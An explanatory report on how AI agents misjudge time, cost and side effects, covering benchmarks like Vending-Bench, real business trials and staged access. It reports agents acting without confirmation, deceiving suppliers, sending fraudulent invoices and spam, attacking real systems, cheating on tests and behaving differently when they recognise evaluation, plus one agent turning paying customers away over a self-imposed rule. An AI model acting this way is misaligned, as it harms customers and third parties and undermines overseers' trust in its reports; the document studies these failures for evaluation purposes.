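A robot that moves at 0.4 metres per second and makes four decisions per second travels 10 centimetres per decision, or step. If it makes only two decisions per second, each step is 20 centimetres, and a path meant to curve around a table becomes twice as large. The network has to adjust the path to the step size, which it can't reliably infer from images alone. A fast robot slowing down for a corner may record the same change between two images as a slow robot at full speed.

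VISTA also receives the robot's last few movements, measured in steps. It can work out how large a step is by comparing these movements with how the view changed. This requires the recorded movements to match the ones the robot actually made. The walking robot whose tool reported a 90-degree turn when it had turned only 11 degrees would have learned the wrong scale.

In an office and workshop, VISTA completed all five runs. A version without the movement record found the right door but hit something in every run. On sharp turns in a hallway, VISTA succeeded in 11 of 12 runs with steps between 2.5 and 20 centimetres, but in none of the three runs with 40-centimetre steps.

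The evidence that the record worked by fixing the scale is weaker. In a test on stored images, the version without the record was slightly more consistent across different spacings between images, although its paths were less accurate. Guerrier and colleagues credit VISTA's consistency mainly to its image encoder, which turns images into numbers.

VISTA hadn't practised either. It learned from recordings of robots that people or other programs had driven. It adds a way to combine a measurement with training in how to use it. A separate model can also supply the scale. *Communication-Efficient Relative Pose Estimation with Vision Foundation Models for Ephemeral Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes a system that compares its own unscaled depths with another model's estimates in metres, then multiplies its measured movements by the ratio.

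### What carries over to a new environment

A bakery needs an agent whose practice helps in a shop it has never seen. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train small models in one environment at a time, then tested them in four others. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points:

| Trained in | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
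|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (web search) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was about 41 points in the environment the model had practised in and 3 points elsewhere. After practice in the grid world, the model's score in the online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

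Practice carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment than to other environments. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The models had evidently learned a lot about that shop, such as which commands it accepts, but less about shopping or acting in general. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a model to forecast its token use on one puzzle.

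Training on several environments, together or one after another, gave a better overall balance and caused little forgetting. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that practice transferred better from environments that give the agent rich information about their state and require complex planning.

Caution can fail to carry over even when skill does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on correct examples of office work, which included asking before deleting anything or sending an email. Before training, the model made 94 irreversible calls, such as deletions and messages, without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training, it made none.

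They then gave the model 547 online-shopping tasks with tools it had never seen. Training raised its success rate from 74% to between 79% and 83%, depending on the training data. But the number of payments, cancellations and refunds it made without asking also rose, from 7 to between 24 and 37. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. When they added a description of each tool's effects and renamed some of the tools during training, the model made 19 of these transactions without asking, still more than before any training.

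None of these experiments tests transfer from a simulated environment to a real one. VISTA worked in rooms that weren't in its training recordings, but those recordings came from real robots. The language-model experiments test transfer between simulations, and a real shop differs from a simulated one in more ways than two simulations usually differ from each other.

### How practice can teach new errors

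A practice environment usually resets after each attempt. If its checking program scores only whether the agent finished, damage costs nothing. Suppose a quick method finishes 95% of tasks but destroys some data in the other 5%, while a careful method finishes 90% and destroys nothing. With 1 point per finished task, the quick method scores 0.95 and the careful one 0.90, so training favours the quick one. If each loss of data costs as much as 20 finished tasks are worth, the quick method's true value is

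$$0.95 - 0.05 \times 20 = -0.05.$$

The careful method is better whenever the damage costs more than one finished task.

Some real checking programs do overlook unwanted changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examined two sets of simulated office and household tasks that researchers also use for training. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from three colleagues who haven't paid for a work dinner. Abrich took a correct run and repeated its last request, so that one colleague received two requests, and the checker still passed the run.

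In 6 of 48 AppWorld tasks, repeating the last action produced a confirmed extra change that the checker missed. When the WorkArena checker ran only after the agent had submitted the form, it passed all 36 runs that filled in a field nobody had mentioned. It passed none of the runs in which Abrich had left out requested work or entered a wrong value. Abrich chose the changes after reading the checkers' code, so these figures don't show how common such gaps are.

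Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner task. All three would give the run with the duplicate request full reward, so under GRPO it would get the same advantage $A_i$ as a correct run. Training would therefore neither encourage nor discourage duplicates. A repaired check that counts the new requests rejected all six faulty runs and accepted all six correct ones. Nobody has trained one agent with the original check and another with the repaired one, so the effect on behaviour remains an inference.

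*Timely Machine* has more direct evidence that practice can do harm. After a model had learned from examples to watch the time, practising without time limits lowered its on-time rate on all three sets of questions. On AIME, it lost most of the improvement it had gained from the examples. The samples were small, but a drop is to be expected when training no longer rewards finishing on time.

It is harder to show that harmless simulations make agents reckless. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) states that agents learn aggressive trial and error where mistakes have no consequences, then behave the same way where mistakes can't be undone. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with an argument rather than an experiment. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that the rate of destructive actions in internal simulations rose from 0.003% for GPT-5.5 to 0.019%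 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes Sol as too eager to finish and too ready to assume permission, which fits the idea that training rewarded finishing. But the two models differ in many ways, so the figures don't isolate the cause.

The same uncertainty applies to the Claude models that attacked real systems. Practice in simulations may have made them more likely to believe they were in one, but they had also been told this in their instructions.

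Training for helpfulness doesn't necessarily eliminate caution. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models first for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gains remained. Both the training and the tests used simulated tools.

Developers can also make the training reward depend on whether the agent does damage. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. When it trained GPT-5.3-Codex, it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone.

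### Practice or instruments?

A policy, in this field, is whatever determines an agent's next action in a given situation. An instrument gives the agent information but leaves its policy alone, while training changes the policy. Some errors need only the information:

| Error | Instrument | Result without further training | Is information enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging time already spent | Clock | Almost no error | Yes |
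| Misjudging distance or size | Measuring tool | Large gains with accurate readings, losses with poor ones | Mostly |
| Missing a deadline | Clock or countdown | Large gains for some models, little for others | Depends on the model |
| Spending a budget badly | Budget counter | More correct answers for the money, but some agents still wouldn't buy a search they needed | Partly |
| Using an old result after a long gap | Timestamps | Little improvement | No |
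| Attacking a system that might be real | Signs that it is real | More doubt, but just as many attacks | No |

In the top two rows, the agent has to report a quantity, so an accurate reading in its context leaves it little to decide. In the other rows, the agent has to act on the information, for example by accepting an offer, repeating a search or stopping. A more precise timestamp won't help if the agent ignores it.

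Forecasts of the agent's own working time don't fit neatly into either group. The agent makes them before the task starts, when there is no elapsed time to measure, and none of these training experiments scored them. Giving the agent a record of how long similar tasks took would be an easy first step, since GPT-5 overestimated much less after learning how far off it had been.

Unlike a clock or a counter, a confirmation step can stop an action whatever the agent's policy is. Agents overstepped far less often in a harness that required the user's approval before continuing. But a user who approves every request without reading it gains little protection.

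The receiving system can also make an error harmless. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which leading agents often repeated an order or other change when they couldn't tell whether the first attempt had gone through. The remedy was an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent resends a request, so that the receiving system carries it out only once. These keys cut repeated changes from 28% to 4%. With a key on the flour order, an agent that resent it while the status was "pending" would still receive only one delivery.

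Training has an advantage over a harness when nobody can write the rule in advance. A harness can require confirmation for every payment, but it can't easily specify when a library catalogue is out of date or when another search is worthwhile. After training, Schmied and colleagues' models tried more of the untested buttons without an extra display to prompt them.

But training changes only the model that receives it, and developers replace models every few months. When Andon Labs changed the café's model, the error went from ordering too much to ordering too little, so training the old model to order less would not have helped the new one.

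## How can evaluations catch these errors before deployment?

Developers replace models so often that anyone who relies on an agent has to test each new model for the old errors. Most benchmarks report the share of tasks an agent finishes, but an agent can finish a task late, at too high a cost or with damage left behind. On VeriHarm-Bench, for example, agents completed nearly every task but usually caused harm along the way.

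Some benchmarks keep records that expose such errors. In the Embodied Agent Arena, Huang and colleagues checked the final state of the simulated world, regardless of what the agent had declared. They also logged the tokens, actions and time each attempt used. The logs showed that long attempts to control a simulated body accounted for most of the tokens the best planners used in failed attempts, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

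### What METR's time horizon measures

An agent's "time horizon" measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how well it judges time. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then finds the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds on half the tasks. For GPT-5, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Suppose two agents each take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. One had forecast two hours and the other 20 minutes. METR would give both the same credit for succeeding, although the first agent's forecast was six times too long. METR's time horizon also doesn't show how long agents work, because, as METR notes, they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

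### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business for months at a time. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine. It emailed wholesalers, set prices and told a second agent when to fill the machine. Each tool call advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated a usual price, usual daily sales and a sensitivity to price changes for each product. For example, if a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2, and sales fall by 1.5% for each 1% added to the price, then at $2.40 it sells seven cans a day, before adjustments for weather, season and day of the week.

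Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing. It treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it couldn't fill the machine. It also recalled the rules incorrectly, concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. It tried to contact the FBI when its account was still being charged the $2 fee.

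Every model Backlund and Petersson tested had runs that broke down because it misread delivery dates, forgot orders or went off on long digressions. They found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so limited memory probably wasn't the main cause.

The scoring also hid misjudgments about how much to order, because it counted unsold stock at its purchase price. In Sonnet's best run, the agent kept ordering new products instead of using what it had in storage. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more cash than the $500 it started with.

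Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* counts only the bank balance after one simulated year, so an agent gains nothing from leftover stock. The new version still starts with $500, but it adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November 2026, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet. The table adds results that Andon Labs published in September:

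| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |

All of these models made a large profit, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about a quarter of that. But no person has earned $63,000 in a test, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

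Ranking agents by balance also leaves out their cost and behaviour. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), one simulated year cost $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the context or the model's reasoning showed it had invented the figure. This rule separates errors of judgement from deception, which needs a different remedy.

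Other benchmarks simulate online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026) has agents run vending machines at several sites. It notes that final results show little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so it also scores how the agent runs individual sites.

### From simulated to real customers

Success in the simulation has been a poor predictor of profit. In August 2025, six months after Sonnet beat the human player, Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit from real vending machines, even though its staff regularly stepped in. A year later, the company's San Francisco shop was also losing money.

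GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619 in Vending-Bench 2, about 19 times its starting balance. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the same model spent 24 hours trying to grow a small iPhone app. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, but the agent's balance fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

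In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a larger trial with newer models, three models each invented and ran five real online businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000 and could not send unsolicited messages.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
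| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little. It also applied a rule about delivering within 24 hours so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Fable sold far more but spent heavily on advertising. About 1.7% of people who clicked its adverts bought something, and its average sale was $63, so it could break even only if a click cost less than about $1.08. If 4% of clicks had led to a sale, which Faisal gives as typical for human-run businesses, it could have paid about $2.54 per click.

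Simulated and real results probably differ partly because Vending-Bench supplies the customers. The agent has to price drinks sensibly, but people will walk past the machine whatever the agent does. The agents in the real trials had to find customers themselves, and mostly failed.

The real trials are also short. Few new businesses run by people make a profit in 77 hours, and nobody ran comparable trials with human managers. The simulation may still predict narrower skills, such as keeping track of stock.

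### Testing judgement as well as completion

A test of an agent's judgement needs a forecast to compare with the result. A company could run it in six steps:

1. **Ask for a forecast.** In a separate session, the agent estimates the time and cost of the task, lists everything it expects to change and states which changes it could undo.
2. **Let it act.** A fresh copy of the agent does the task without seeing the forecast, so that it doesn't simply spend the amount it predicted.
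3. **Measure from outside.** The testers take the time from their own clock, the cost from bills and the outcome from the place where it should have happened. The agent's final report doesn't count.
4. **Score the forecasts.** They calculate bias, deviation and slope separately for time and cost, and include the failed attempts, which also used time and money.
5. **Inspect the side effects.** They compare everything the agent could have changed before and after the task, because a check of the requested changes alone would miss a duplicate order.
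6. **Repeat the test.** They show some copies of the agent the true results and give others no feedback. If only the informed copies improve on the next set of tasks, the improvement probably comes from the feedback and not from easier tasks.

The repeat tests should include an environment the agent hasn't practised in, with different prices, units and tools. The small models that Xi and colleagues trained improved far more in environments where they had practised than in others, so testing them only in familiar ones would have made them look more capable than they were.

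### Ten deliveries

Suppose a bakery asks an agent to arrange ten deliveries of bread and promises its customers that each will take at most 45 minutes. The agent forecasts half the true cost every time, and it forecasts 30 minutes whatever the distance:

| Deliveries | Forecast cost, each | Actual cost, each | Forecast time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 short | €10 | €20 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
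| 4 medium | €20 | €40 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 3 long | €40 | €80 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |

One of the long deliveries goes to the wrong address, so the agent completes nine out of ten. While correcting another customer's details, it also cancels that customer's order for the following week.

| Score | Result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 9 of 10 | One delivery failed |
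| Completed within 45 minutes | 7 of 10 | Two more arrived late |
| Cost forecasts | Bias 0.5, deviation 2, slope 1 | Doubling every forecast would correct it |
| Time forecasts | Bias 1, deviation 1.5, slope 0 | The agent can't tell long trips from short ones |
| Unrequested changes | 1 | The bakery has lost next week's order |

The bakery loses money despite a completion rate of 90%. If it charges each customer 1.5 times the forecast cost, and the customer who received no bread pays nothing, it takes in €285 and spends €460.

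Ten deliveries are enough to show that the agent underestimates costs if all ten estimates are too low. If it were equally likely to guess too high or too low, all ten errors would be in the same direction only about once in 500 tests. But ten deliveries give only a rough estimate of reliability, because an agent that succeeds on nine of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

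Suppose the agent sees the bills, and its cost forecasts for the next ten deliveries have a bias of 0.95. The bakery then tries the agent in another town, where couriers charge by weight, and the bias returns to 0.5. The agent has learned to double its estimates for the first town's vans, but it hasn't learned to look up what a courier charges.

### Giving access in stages

A good result in a simulation is a reason to try an agent on real work, but not to give it full access at once. The bakery could extend its access in stages:

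| Stage | What the agent can do | Errors that can show up |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read real orders and bills, and write down what it would do | Wrong quantities, prices and forecasts |
| Reversible actions | Place orders that the bakery can cancel without charge | Duplicate orders, missed deadlines and steps the agent didn't check |
| Irreversible actions | Make payments and write to outsiders, with a spending cap and approval for large sums | Harm to customers and suppliers |

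The bakery should decide in advance what the agent must achieve to move on, such as cost forecasts with a bias between 0.8 and 1.25 and no unexplained changes in 300 tasks. The bakery should also test whether it can reverse the second-stage actions, since Waghmare and Sufi found reversibility hard to judge from a tool's documentation.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) shows what can happen without such stages. The company gave each of seven agents $300 and an unlocked computer, and told them to make as much money as possible. After email providers blocked its messages, an agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices. An agent running on Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. None of the agents earned anything in 72 hours.

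At a read-only stage, these invoices would have been drafts for someone to review. But no one would have learned how the agent reacts when a provider blocks its email, because that happens only once it can send messages. An agent that passes the early stages therefore still needs close supervision in the last one.

### When the model recognises the test

Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the paper about the original version, including how the simulation sets demand. According to 新智元, it suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than it could have for the same goods. Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the reason for the model's low score.

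Recognising a test can also make a model look better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt the model into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single task, and the post describes them as tentative.

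cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic reports how often its models recognise tests but not how much this changes what they do. By Anthropic's measure, awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Testers can estimate the effect by running the same tasks with and without such a sentence, as peralice did. They can't assume its direction, because the awareness may have cost Fable money in one test and made it more honest in another.

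Removing every sign of a test isn't a complete solution either, because models can also make the opposite mistake. Most of the Claude models that broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises thought those real systems were part of a simulation.

### Errors too rare to see

Some errors are so rare that a test of ordinary length will probably miss them. If an error occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

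$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n.$$

After 300 runs without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free runs. If one delivery in 1,000 leads to a mistake that costs the bakery €50,000, those mistakes average €50 per delivery, more than the €46 an average delivery costs in the example. METR gives a similar reason for not publishing the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time. Measuring it would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

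Testers can look for rare errors more efficiently by creating conditions that make them likely, such as an ambiguous request or an order that stays "pending". These tests can show that an agent is capable of an error, but the agent will make it much more often in them than in ordinary work. A spending cap or approval step is still necessary when a single mistake could be ruinous.

### Training to the test

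A developer can also raise a benchmark score by training a model on that benchmark or on close copies of it. The model may then learn how one simulated market responds to prices without getting better at running a business. Changing the products, suppliers and rules between tests makes this harder. Keeping some versions secret also helps, but makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. Backlund and Petersson also warn that training models to do well on Vending-Bench may make them better at acquiring money, which could be dangerous in itself.

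Records from real businesses are one source of new tests. Petersson (2026), in the talk *Vending-Bench*, describes turning the operating histories of Andon Labs' cafés, shops and radio stations into evaluations that anyone can repeat. For example, a test could stop the Stockholm café's record an hour before the bakery's order deadline and check whether a new model orders bread. The record can't show how customers or suppliers would have reacted to a decision Mona never made, so a tester would have to simulate their replies or try the decision in a real café.
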